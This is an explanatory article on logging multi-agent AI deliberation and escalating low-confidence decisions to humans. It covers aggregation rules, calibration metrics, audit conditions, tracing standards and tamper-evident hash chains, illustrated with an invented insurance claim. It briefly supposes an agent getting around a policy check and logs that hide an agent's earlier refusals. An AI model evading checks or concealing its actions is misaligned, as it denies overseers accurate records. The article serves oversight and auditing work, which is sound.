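# Auditable logs of multi-agent deliberation and confidence-based escalation to humans

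## What are a deliberation log and an escalation threshold?

A deliberation log is the stored record of what several AI agents received, said and did on the way to a joint decision. An escalation threshold is the minimum confidence the group must have in its answer; below it, the system passes the case to a human instead of acting. Both exist because a group of language models (programs trained to produce text) can settle on a firm answer that is wrong. The threshold is meant to catch such errors before the system acts, while people can use the log to explain them afterwards. The log makes the system auditable, meaning that it keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to reconstruct a decision and judge it.

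In this field, an agent is a language model that produces messages or actions using the instructions, and often the tools, it is given, such as a search engine or a database. Deliberation is an exchange in which several agents propose, challenge and revise answers before the system issues a single decision. A round is one pass in which each agent may respond to what the others said before. A trace is the log of a single run.

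### Rounds and decision rules

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) describes the standard protocol. In the first round, each agent answers alone. In every later round, each agent reads the others' answers from the previous round and keeps or changes its own. A majority vote over the final answers decides the result. When the researchers varied the number of rounds for ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two and stayed flat through five. Most of the corrections happened in the first exchange, so a log that kept only the final round would miss them.

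In recent controlled comparisons, debate mostly fails to beat a single model with equal compute, though these comparisons rely heavily on small, freely downloadable models. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) found in *Think More or Read More?* that sampling one model repeatedly and taking a vote did as well as or better than debate in 93% of 980 matched settings. Ferreira and colleagues found that debate tied or lost on every task with a vote. The main contrary result is from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), who found in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* that debate led by 1.3 points on a hard multiple-choice exam. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) argues in *PACE* that communication can help if agents hold different evidence, have an outside check on their answers, or run on models that make different mistakes.

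The group still needs a rule for turning several answers into one. In a majority vote, each agent votes once and the answer with the most votes wins. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compares this with three other ballots, in which agents rank the answers, approve as many as they like, or divide 25 points among them. The approval ballot ended without a decision in 59% of cases, because the agents often approved everything. The paper also tests consensus rules, under which the agents keep talking until more than half, more than 66% or all of them agree. Voting did better on reasoning tasks and consensus on knowledge tasks, though nearly all of the reasoning advantage came from two of the three datasets.

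The best way to reach a decision may also depend on model size. *L-MAD* (2026) reports that in legal reasoning, consensus worked better with larger models and voting worked better with small ones. The small models tended to adopt the first or dominant line of argument even when it was flawed. Agents can also agree unanimously on a wrong answer, a failure known as wrong consensus, so unanimity alone is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

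Another design lets the most confident agent speak in each round. Every agent privately returns a candidate answer and a confidence score, and the agent with the highest score writes a public message for the rest to read. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, audited 4,181 traces of this design, in which three copies of one model worked on olympiad mathematics. The answer changed between the private reply and the public message in 20.4% of the pairs they could compare. A log of the public discussion alone would therefore often show a different answer from the one that got the agent selected.

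The answer with the highest confidence score is also not reliably a good one. Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with a second model and with biology questions. In three of the four combinations of model and subject, the most confident agent did worse than a random pick among the usable answers, by 11 percentage points in the worst case.

It is also possible to average the agents' probabilities. Each agent gives a probability for every possible answer, and the system takes a weighted average, which statisticians call a linear opinion pool. For an answer y and N agents the formula is

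P(y) = w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y) + … + w_N p_N(y),

where pᵢ(y) is the probability that agent i gives to y, and the weights w add up to 1. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, use this rule with three different models, four rounds and equal weights. Their reason for preferring it to a vote is that a vote discards strength of preference: an agent at 0.60 and an agent at 0.99 count the same. There are compromises between the two, such as votes weighted by each agent's confidence. The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) cites one comparison in which votes weighted by adjusted confidence figures did slightly better than both plain votes and votes weighted by the raw figures.

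### An invented insurance claim

The following case is invented. An insurer has three agents that read each claim and choose between paying it, refusing it and asking the customer for more documents. On one claim they end their last round with these probabilities:

| | Pay | Refuse | Ask for documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Agent B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Agent C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
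| Equal-weight average | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The average for paying is (0.70 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.60, and the average for refusing is (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.30. All three agents give 0.10 to asking for documents, so its average is also 0.10.

The majority vote, the most confident agent and the opinion pool all favor paying the claim, but with different levels of confidence. The vote is unanimous, so its confidence is 1.00 if the insurer measures confidence by the share of votes. The most confident agent has a confidence of 0.70, and the pool has 0.60. If the insurer sets its threshold at 0.65, the claim goes to a human when the threshold applies to the pool, but the insurer pays at once when it applies to either of the other two. The insurer therefore has to specify which measure of confidence the threshold applies to.

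The answer is fairly stable. Wang and colleagues prove that if no agent's probabilities move by more than e, the pool's probabilities move by no more than e, and the leading answer stays ahead as long as its lead is larger than 2e. Payment leads by 0.30, so every agent's probabilities could shift by less than 0.15 and the pool would still favour payment. The decision to escalate is much more sensitive to small changes. If each agent had put 0.05 more on payment, the pool would have reached 0.65 and the insurer would have paid without a human seeing the claim.

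The rules give different answers on other claims. If A and B both state (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and C states (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), the vote is two to one for paying. The most confident agent, C, favors refusing. Pooling also leads to refusal, with 0.57 for refusing and 0.35 for paying.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence of 0.60 helps an operator only if they know how often answers with that confidence have been right in the past. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. Suppose the pool gave its leading answer a confidence of 0.60 on each of 100 past claims. If 60 of those answers were right, the pool is well calibrated at that level. If only 45 were right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

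The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the number of all answers. Say the insurer has 400 old claims. On 300 of them the confidence was about 0.90 and 240 answers were right, which is 80% and leaves a gap of 0.10. On the other 100 the confidence was about 0.60 and 65 were right, a gap of 0.05 in the opposite direction. The ECE is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0875. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so the figure alone does not tell the insurer whether its agents claim too much or too little.

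Discrimination is the ability of a score to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose two right answers scored 0.90 and 0.70 and two wrong ones scored 0.80 and 0.60. The right answer has the higher score in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, all except 0.70 and 0.80, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher.

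A confidence score can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. A system that reports 0.60 on every claim and is right on 60% of them has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for escalation, because no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A system that reports 0.98 whenever it is right and 0.92 whenever it is wrong, and is right half the time, has an AUROC of 1. If both scores fall into one bin, its ECE is 0.45, the difference between its average confidence of 0.95 and its accuracy of 0.50. A threshold of 0.95 would send all of its errors and none of its correct answers to a human, but finding that threshold requires a set of past answers marked right or wrong.

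Real systems show a milder form of the same split. In the olympiad traces that Jiang and colleagues audited, the agents' stated confidence averaged 79% and their accuracy was 52%, but the AUROC was 0.72, so the ranking still carried some information. Jiang and colleagues then applied isotonic regression, which maps each level of stated confidence to the accuracy seen at that level and never lets the mapped value fall as stated confidence rises. On answers held back from the fitting, the ECE dropped from 0.278 to 0.008. The AUROC barely moved, from 0.721 to 0.720, as expected from a correction that changes the scale and leaves the order almost unchanged.

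After such a correction, a score can have a low ECE and still barely separate right answers from wrong ones. With the second model on the same kind of mathematics, the raw AUROC was 0.440, meaning that the more confident answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. The correction lowered the ECE to 0.001, close to perfect, but raised the AUROC to only 0.530. An operator who checked only calibration would have approved this score, even though it is almost no help in deciding which answers to trust.

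Deliberation can make calibration worse. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.271 after five copies of a small model debated, compared with 0.079 for five independent answers to the same exam questions. This result covers only one model and one benchmark, but it is a reason to measure a group's confidence after it deliberates instead of relying on figures from its members working alone.

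### Why the log and the threshold need each other

How high a threshold should be depends partly on how much harm a wrong action would do compared with the reviewer time needed to check it. The operator also has to know how often answers at each confidence level turn out right, and can learn this from a log of past cases with known outcomes. In Jiang and colleagues' study, a threshold of 0.7 on the raw confidence scores kept 75% of the agents' answers. An operator who took the scores at face value would have expected at least 70% of those answers to be right, but only 59% were. After recalibration, the same threshold kept 14% of the answers, and 91% of those were right. These figures are for single agents' answers in stored traces. Nobody reran the system with the corrected scores, so the figures do not show how a live escalation rule would have performed.

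For this to work, the log has to hold more than final answers. Wang and colleagues set their threshold using half of the questions in each subject, roughly 400 to 675, for which they had the right answers and the agents' stated probabilities. They computed a separate threshold for every round, which requires the probabilities from every round. Their method also assumes that the agents and the procedure stay the same across old and new cases. If the insurer replaces agent B's model in March, the traces from January come from a different group of agents.

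The reviewer also needs the log to see why the agents disagreed. Suppose the invented claim, at 0.60, goes to a claims handler. She can learn little from the three averaged probabilities except that the agents leaned towards paying. In the log she finds that agent C moved towards refusal after pointing out that the repair invoice is dated before the accident, and that neither A nor B mentioned the invoice. She can check the date in a minute. Without the log, she would have to work through the whole claim herself or accept the leading answer.

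Her ruling then goes into the log as the outcome of that case, and the insurer can use it when it next sets the threshold. Every escalated claim gets a human ruling, but a claim that the system paid by itself gets one only if somebody complains or checks, and a customer who was paid by mistake has little reason to complain. The insurer would therefore have the least information about the cases above its threshold, which the system decides without a human. To correct for that, it would need people to judge a random sample of the automatic decisions as well.

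## What must be recorded to reconstruct a group decision?

The handler in the invented insurance case could work quickly because the log held agent C's remark about the invoice. Had the system saved only the three final probabilities, she could not have counted on recovering the remark by running the agents again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so perhaps none of the agents would mention the invoice in a second run. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) lists this lack of repeatability among the obstacles to auditing. The insurer therefore has to decide what to store before the first claim arrives.

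### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three easily confused terms. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with its rules and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. Auditability means having enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing and judging what happened from that evidence. If an insurer pays for auditing without having auditability, the auditors will find little they can use.

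Their main claim is that no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable. An auditor's verdict, they say, must cover the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each of these five parts depends on a different property of the record, so there are five conditions for auditability.

### Five conditions for an audit

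Action recoverability means that an auditor can tell from the record what the agents did. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions, such as payments, database queries and approvals, that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the share of necessary fields that are kept, averaged over the recorded actions. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log entry for a database query that omits the search terms and the results. If the insurer's agents make 20 such queries and the log has an entry for each, but each entry has only two of the five necessary fields, the coverage rate is 1 and the fidelity is 0.4.

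Lifecycle coverage concerns which phases of a run the log records, such as first attempts, checks, retries and approvals. Suppose a log shows that an agent read customer records and then sent an email, but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier email, the agent changed the content, and a person approved the new version. An auditor cannot tell from this log whether the run was clean or the agent tried to get around the check. One metric gives the share of phases recorded. Another, the gap burden, gives the total length of the missing phases, because a record that covers 90% of phases may lack one step or a thousand.

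These metrics compare the record with what happened, which an auditor with only the record does not know. A developer could compute them in a test with a second, independent recorder. Nian and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. Unless the system marks the start and end of each phase, a missing approval phase may mean either that nobody approved the action or that the system failed to log the approval.

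Policy checkability means that a program can decide from the record whether the system followed a rule, such as one requiring user approval before a certain tool is used. The program can find that the system complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to decide. The main metric is the share of rules that can be decided from the record, and a second is the delay between a violation and when the record reveals it. The framework covers only rules that a program can check against stored fields. A ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer requires a judgment about meaning, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem.

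Attributing responsibility requires a chain from the component that acted back to whoever started the task. Attribution fails if agent A hands a task to agent B, B uses a third-party add-on to fetch sensitive data, and the log names only B. The metrics are the share of actions with a complete chain and the average length of chain that an auditor can recover. A chain poorly represents a vote or an opinion pool because several agents produce the outcome together. For such cases, Nian and colleagues propose a network of who influenced whom, but they do not recover one in their experiments.

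Evidence integrity means that nobody has altered the record unnoticed. The scale has four levels, which from weakest to strongest are no protection, a record that only accepts additions, cryptographically linked entries, and digital signatures. A second metric is the time needed to verify the record. A database table that staff can edit may appear to satisfy the other four conditions and still be worthless as evidence, because somebody may have changed it after a complaint.

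A run counts as auditable if seven of these ten metrics meet limits the operator sets. A good result on one metric cannot make up for a bad result on another. Nian and colleagues offer no empirical guidance on where to set the limits, so two insurers could both call their systems auditable while meeting very different standards. Their proposed disclosure card is easier to compare. It has six questions for the operator, one about each of the five conditions and one about what happens when logs are missing.

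### How one missing field makes a rule uncheckable

Nian and colleagues also prove a proposition about rules. Let π be a rule, F the set of fields needed to decide it, and S the set of steps in the run whose entries could help to decide it. If S is not empty and some field in F is missing from the entries for every step in S, then π cannot be decided from the record. This is because deciding π requires the entries for S to supply every field in F between them.

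This result has a large practical consequence, though Nian and colleagues concede that it is not deep. A log's schema is the fixed list of fields that its entries can contain. If the designer leaves a field out of the schema, every entry will lack it, and recording more entries will not supply it.

A log of the invented claim, in order of time, might look like this:

| No. | Who | What happened | What they could see | Approval |
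|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System | Opened a claim for €3,200; rule: equal-weight pool, threshold 0.65 | | |
| 2 | Agent A, round 1 | Pay 0.70, refuse 0.20, documents 0.10 | Claim form, invoice | |
| 3 | Agent B, round 1 | Pay 0.60, refuse 0.30, documents 0.10 | Claim form | |
| 4 | Agent C, round 1 | Pay 0.70, refuse 0.20, documents 0.10 | Claim form, invoice | |
| 5 | Agents A and B, round 2 | No change | As before, plus entries 2–4 | |
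| 6 | Agent C, round 2 | Pay 0.50, refuse 0.40, documents 0.10; objection: the invoice predates the accident | As before, plus entries 2–4 | |
| 7 | System | Pool gives 0.60 to paying; sent the claim to a handler | Entries 1–6 | |
| 8 | Handler | Closed the review; note: "garage confirms misprinted date" | Entries 1–7 | Payment approved |
| 9 | System | Paid €3,200 | | |

Suppose the insurer has three rules. The routing rule sends every claim with a pooled confidence below 0.65 to a handler. The weighting rule requires equal weights in the pool. Under the approval rule, the system may pay an escalated claim only after a handler approves the payment. An auditor can check all three. Averaging the final probabilities for paying with equal weights again gives 0.60, the claim went to a handler, and she approved the payment before the system made it.

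Without the approval column, the auditor can still confirm the routing and the weights, but the approval rule becomes undecidable. The log shows that the handler closed her review and that the money went out afterwards. Her note sounds like an approval, but she may have closed the review by asking for a corrected invoice, and a software fault may have released the payment. The share of decidable rules falls from 3/3 to 2/3. The insurer can ask her what she decided, but it then depends on her memory. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a field that left no trace in the record.

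The proposition requires somewhat more than an auditor needs. If the pool had given 0.80 to paying, the approval rule would not have applied, and the auditor could have seen this from the confidence alone. In the formal version, each rule has one fixed list of required fields, so the rule would still count as undecidable. The insurer would learn more by counting the cases in which it can decide each rule.

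### How common are such gaps?

Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) and present the results as evidence that current software falls short. They used Agent Audit, a program from their own group that looks for security flaws in code without running it. The scan produced 617 findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model, which can let an attacker run commands or extract data.

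These figures measure security, which is only a rough proxy for auditability. A tool can accept a dangerous command and still log it word for word, although Nian and colleagues argue that a system with unchecked tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy records. The count is also uncertain, since only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the group scanned a seventh project, OpenClaw, with a later version of the scanner, automatic triage marked 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives. Most of those concerned privileges that OpenClaw grants to its extensions on purpose, so the rate may differ for the other six projects. The survey includes no commercial systems.

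Their review of eleven earlier tools and frameworks is more relevant to logging. By their own grading, none covers all five conditions, and the weakest areas are lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity.

Better records need not slow a system down much. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, another tool from their group, which intercepts each tool call before it runs. It stores the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and decision, with separate states for calls it allowed, blocked or held for a human. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. But because Aegis works on tool calls, a discussion that involves no tools would leave no entry of its own.

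### Why a transcript is not enough

A full transcript of the discussion would fill part of that gap. A reader of the insurer's transcript would see that C mentioned the invoice, but could not tell whether C meant it as a reason to stop the payment, whether A and B took it into account, or whether anyone settled the point. *Auditable Public Artifacts for Model-Independent Deliberation* (Mashayekhi, 2026) proposes a format that makes these things explicit.

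The proposal is an experimental Internet-Draft, a working document in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. A single independent researcher wrote the draft, which is not a standard and expires on 13 February 2027. The evidence behind it is thin and consists of one completed twelve-round exchange, a stress test that stopped in round 2, some prototype tests, and fifteen test cases for a single implementation.

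In this format, a deliberation consists of entries of seven types:

| Type | Purpose | Required content |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Puts forward a proposition | The statement |
| Evidence | Supports another entry | The content and the kind of source |
| Objection | Challenges an entry or an assumption | The statement, whether it is blocking, and a link to its target |
| Revision | Replaces an earlier position | The new statement and a link to the old one |
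| Decision | States the outcome | Provisional or final, what became of the objections, and open issues |
| Failure | Reports that processing could not finish | A code, a description, and whether a retry is possible |
| Termination | Reports how the deliberation ended | Completed, suspended, cancelled, deadlocked or exhausted |

Entries link to earlier entries, and each link can have a type such as "supports", "objects-to", "revises" or "considers". An auditor can follow the links from a decision back to the claims and evidence behind it. Each piece of evidence must also be labelled as an observation from a verified trace, material from an outside source, a model's analysis, or a hypothesis. If agent B estimates the repair at €3,000, the estimate is labelled as a model's analysis, and nobody may later present it as a quote from the garage.

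Nobody may overwrite an entry once it is in the log. A correction is a new entry with a link to the old one, so the earlier position remains visible. Failed attempts must also stay in the log, even after a retry succeeds.

The most distinctive rule is that a final decision may not hide an unresolved blocking objection. If C marks its remark about the invoice as blocking, the rule applies even if all three agents favor payment, because majority agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient to close a decision. If the agents deadlock, the record must preserve the objection.

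The rule has two weak points. The draft applies it to objections that are "reachable" from the decision through links. Links run from newer entries to older ones, so C's objection links to the claim it challenges, but the claim doesn't link back. On a plain reading, the objection would not be reachable from a decision that cites only the claim. An auditor therefore needs all the entries, not only those the decision cites. The draft also requires a public response to each blocking objection but doesn't specify who may give it or what makes it adequate.

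### The fields a deliberation needs

Mashayekhi's basic format has no fields for the speaker, the time, the model or the prompt (the text the model received). It also does not allow decimal numbers, so an agent's 0.70 would have to be recorded as the integer 70 or as text. An operator can add the missing fields in an extension, but a record without them would fail Nian and colleagues' test of responsibility attribution.

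The log must record what each agent could see when it spoke, which is perhaps the easiest thing to overlook. In the insurer's log, A had the invoice and did not mention it, whereas B never received it. Their silence looks identical in a transcript, but A's may point to careless reading, while B's indicates a fault in how the system distributes documents.

The log should include agents' private answers as well as their public messages, because Jiang and colleagues often found that the two differed. It should also include both the raw confidence and any corrected value. In their study, the same threshold let through far more answers on the raw scale than on the corrected one, so a logged "0.7" is ambiguous unless the scale is recorded. Whether to log agents' private reasoning is a separate dispute, and Mashayekhi's draft forbids requiring agents to disclose it in order to take part.

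Dissent needs a field of its own because a number does not contain its reasons. de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, show how such a record can look. At the AI lab of the bank Santander, they had six evaluators assess six designs for protocols that let computers agree even when some of them are faulty. Three evaluators ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4. For every design, each evaluator's record had three parts:

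- a score from 0 to 1;
- a recommendation to accept or veto;
- a list of objections, each of which had to name a concrete, checkable defect.

The score came from a questionnaire in which "yes" counted 1, "partial" 0.5 and "no" 0, and the log kept the answers. An auditor can therefore trace a low score to particular answers, which is impossible when a model just states a number. The rule for settling objections is also stricter than Mashayekhi's, because the evaluator that raised an objection must withdraw it or acknowledge a written rebuttal.

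The study also shows why the log must identify the aggregation rule, with its version and settings. The researchers kept the designs and the evaluators fixed and changed only the rule:

| Rule | Designs accepted, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Any evaluator can veto | 0 |
| Average score of at least 0.6 | 6 |
| Rule designed by the evaluators, version 1 | 2 |
| The same rule with revised settings, version 2 | 3 |

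An auditor who had every score and objection but not the rule could not tell whether the system had decided correctly. The log designed by de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz therefore records the rule's version and parameters, the support for each design in every round, and the reason the discussion ended. They ran each rule once, without human reviewers, and report no test in which an outsider reconstructed the decisions from the log alone. They also note that a log lets people inspect a wrong decision but does not correct it.

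The log should also record the model and prompt versions, because a provider can update a model without changing its product name, and an operator can change an agent's instructions with one edit. If the insurer told agent B in March to be stricter about missing documents, an auditor reading a February case needs the February instructions.

The log should include every retry, because keeping only the final answer can hide a selection effect. Suppose agent C refuses the claim twice in a format the software cannot read, then gives a readable answer in favor of payment. A log with only the third answer would omit the two refusals and make C appear to agree. The entry for a human approval should identify the person and include the time, the decision and the material on screen, since an approval means less if the handler saw only the averaged probabilities.

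All this produces a large record with a good deal of personal data. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that keeping full records can conflict with data-protection rules, but they do not work out a solution. An organization could control access or remove sensitive details, but any detail it removes may be required to apply some rule.

### What tracing conventions capture

Few operators will build such a log from scratch, because monitoring software already produces traces. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines a common format for these traces. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation that can contain other spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* list spans for creating an agent, invoking one remotely or within the same program, invoking a workflow, and executing a tool. In an example from Greptime (2026), a database company,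 the span for creating an agent records the operation, the agent's name and the model provider. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* add a span for each call to a model, with the requested model in the span's name.

Recording the content of prompts and responses is optional, according to OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software. With that option off, the insurer's trace would show that three agents ran, on which models and for how long, but not their arguments or probabilities. OpenTelemetry's list of agent spans has none for a round, a vote or an objection. PlexusOne's *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions for Agentic AI*, a third-party extension, also lists communication and delegation between agents as missing.

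The table compares OpenTelemetry's conventions with Mashayekhi's draft on the fields that a deliberation needs:

| Field | OpenTelemetry | Mashayekhi's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent could see | Prompt text, if switched on | Links to earlier entries; no prompts |
| Private and public answers | Response text, if switched on | Public entries only |
| Confidence | No listed span | No basic field |
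| Dissent | No listed span | Objection entries |
| Aggregation rule | No listed span | No standard form |
| Model version | Requested model | No basic field |
| Retries | A span for each model call | Failure entries |
| Human approval | No listed span | Decision entries, without a field for who decided |

An operator can fill most of these gaps by adding custom attributes to OpenTelemetry spans, but an outside auditor then has to learn what each operator's attributes mean. The official conventions are also still in development, and TrueFoundry, another vendor, advises users to track the version rather than assume the names are final.

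PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes the history of data. It covers things, the activities that used or produced them, and the people, organizations or software responsible. An operator could use it to state that agent C's second answer drew on the invoice and on entries 2 to 4, or that the system paid on the handler's behalf. It suits recording what an agent relied on and who delegated what to whom. Its core vocabulary has no terms for confidence, objections or votes, so those again need custom additions.

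Work on a common format for agent records has started. One Internet-Draft proposes audit records that link intent, delegation, authorization and execution. The IETF session request *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* lists a data model for records among the parts that would have to be entirely new. For now, the insurer would have to define its own fields for confidence, dissent, the aggregation rule and approvals, and give auditors a written definition of each.

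## How can an auditor tell whether a log was altered or is incomplete?

Suppose the insurer's log has every field an auditor needs, and the €3,200 claim later turns out to be fraudulent. The insurer wrote and stores the log, and it has a reason to hide any warning it ignored. Someone may have changed, removed or reordered entries after the system wrote them (a failure of integrity), or the system may never have recorded some events (a failure of completeness). Cryptography protects strongly against integrity failures with little computation, but it gives very little protection against missing events.

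### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a tiny change to the text gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. The hashes in this example are invented and only four characters long.

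The system hashes each new entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

| No. | Previous hash | Content | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | Opened a claim for €3,200 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 3fa1 | Agent C: pay 0.50; objection: the invoice predates the accident | 8c27 |
| 3 | 8c27 | Handler: payment approved | d05e |

In symbols, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where eᵢ is the content of entry i, H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

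Suppose a manager deletes agent C's objection from entry 2, and an auditor then recomputes the chain from the top. Entry 1 still hashes to 3fa1, but the shortened entry 2 hashes to 61b9, while the log has 8c27. If the manager also replaces the stored 8c27 with 61b9, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still has 8c27 as its previous hash.

A manager with full access to the database can also recompute entry 3, which gives, say, a714, and the chain is consistent again. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) puts the time for one chain update at under 15 microseconds (millionths of a second), so an operator could recompute a million entries in about 15 seconds.

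The insurer can make sure a rewrite would be noticed by giving the latest hash to someone it does not control, which is called anchoring. If it sent d05e to an outside auditor on the day of the payment, the auditor can detect the rewrite because the new chain ends in a714. The auditor needs only that hash and sees nothing of the claim. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a chained log for agents and concedes that a rewrite of the whole database can be detected only with an outside copy of the latest hash.

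Anchoring protects only what is already in the chain. If the insurer anchors the log every evening and the manager deletes the objection in the afternoon, before that day's anchoring, the auditor receives the hash of the altered log.

Without an anchor, the chain also doesn't show whether entries were deleted from its end. If entry 3 is deleted, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. In a short test reported in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the check caught edited entries and forged signatures but not entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should have been.

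### Signatures and Merkle trees

A digital signature ties an entry to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. If the handler signs her approval with a key that only she holds, the insurer cannot forge the approval or alter it later.

That protection disappears if the insurer's server holds the key that signs every entry, since a manager who controls the server can rewrite the chain and sign it again. Some systems use one shared secret to make and check an authentication mark, so anyone who can check the mark can also produce it. Kodathala's system authenticates user messages this way, and Kodathala notes that the method gives a third party no proof of authorship.

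Hash chains are awkward when an auditor cares about a single entry. To confirm that entry 2 belongs to a chain with a known final hash, the auditor has to work through everything after it, including other customers' claims. A Merkle tree avoids this. The system hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, the root. With four entries:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄).

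To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the insurer gives the auditor entry 3, h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines that hash with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₃₄ with h₁₂, and compares the result with the root that the insurer stored externally. The proof needs two extra hashes for a log of four entries and one more each time the log doubles. A log of a million entries needs about 20 (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

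Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, measured such proofs in a recorder for agents on personal computers. At 10,000 entries, a proof took 14 hashes and 448 bytes, matching the calculated size. Producing it took 19 milliseconds because the prototype loads the whole tree each time, and a test with 100,000 entries was impractical. The figure for a million entries is therefore a calculated proof size, and the study did not time proofs for a log that large.

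Merkle trees also allow consistency proofs, which show that an older log is the unchanged beginning of a newer one. An auditor who kept January's root can check in June that January's entries are unchanged. Zhang says the tree does not stop a person with full control of the computer from rebuilding the log, unless an outside party holds a root.

### How strong is the protection, and what does it cost?

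To the four-level integrity scale of Nian and colleagues, the last column below adds what a dishonest insider could still do at each level.

| Level | Protection | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Change anything unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries | Alter the text of an entry in storage |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Recompute the whole chain |
| 3 | Signed | Recompute and sign again, with access to the key |

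The scale's ranking is misleading because it has no level for anchoring. An unsigned chain is level 2 even if its latest hash goes to an auditor every night, which prevents an insider from secretly rewriting entries more than a day old. A chain signed with a key on the insurer's own server is level 3, although it doesn't prevent the insurer from secretly rewriting old entries.

Aegis, the level 3 tool from Nian and colleagues, had a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds. That figure covers a whole interception, including extracting the text, a network round trip, classifying the risk and applying the rules, so it doesn't isolate the time spent on hashing and signing. In the same test, 95% of calls took at most 14.7 milliseconds and 99% at most 23.1.

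The cryptography alone takes much less time. On ordinary hardware, *Authenticated Workflows* reports about 0.1 milliseconds to create a signature and slightly less to verify one. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* took about 0.17 milliseconds on a laptop to run all its checks on a request with one tool call. Compared with a model call of a second or more, these delays are too small to justify leaving a log unprotected.

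### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine these techniques and measure what each one adds. Their prototype records every agent action as an event with eight fields:

- the action the model proposed;
- the rules that applied and their verdicts;
- any human approval;
- the command that actually ran;
- its effects;
- the sources the agent had consulted;
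- the versions of the software;
- who delegated the task.

It leaves out the model's reasoning on purpose, partly because reasoning varies between model versions and partly because providers may forbid logging it.

The recorder writes each event in a format in which the same content always produces the same bytes. Otherwise, two programs could order the fields differently and get different hashes for the same event. The recorder chains the events and, in the main test, builds a Merkle tree for every batch of 100. It then hashes the tree's root Mₜ with the previous batch's result to get Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. It publishes only Rₜ and a pointer to the previous batch, both on a public blockchain.

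To test the protection, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions for each type of attack. The table shows how many attempts each configuration detected:

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Delete an entry | 0/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Reorder entries | 0/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
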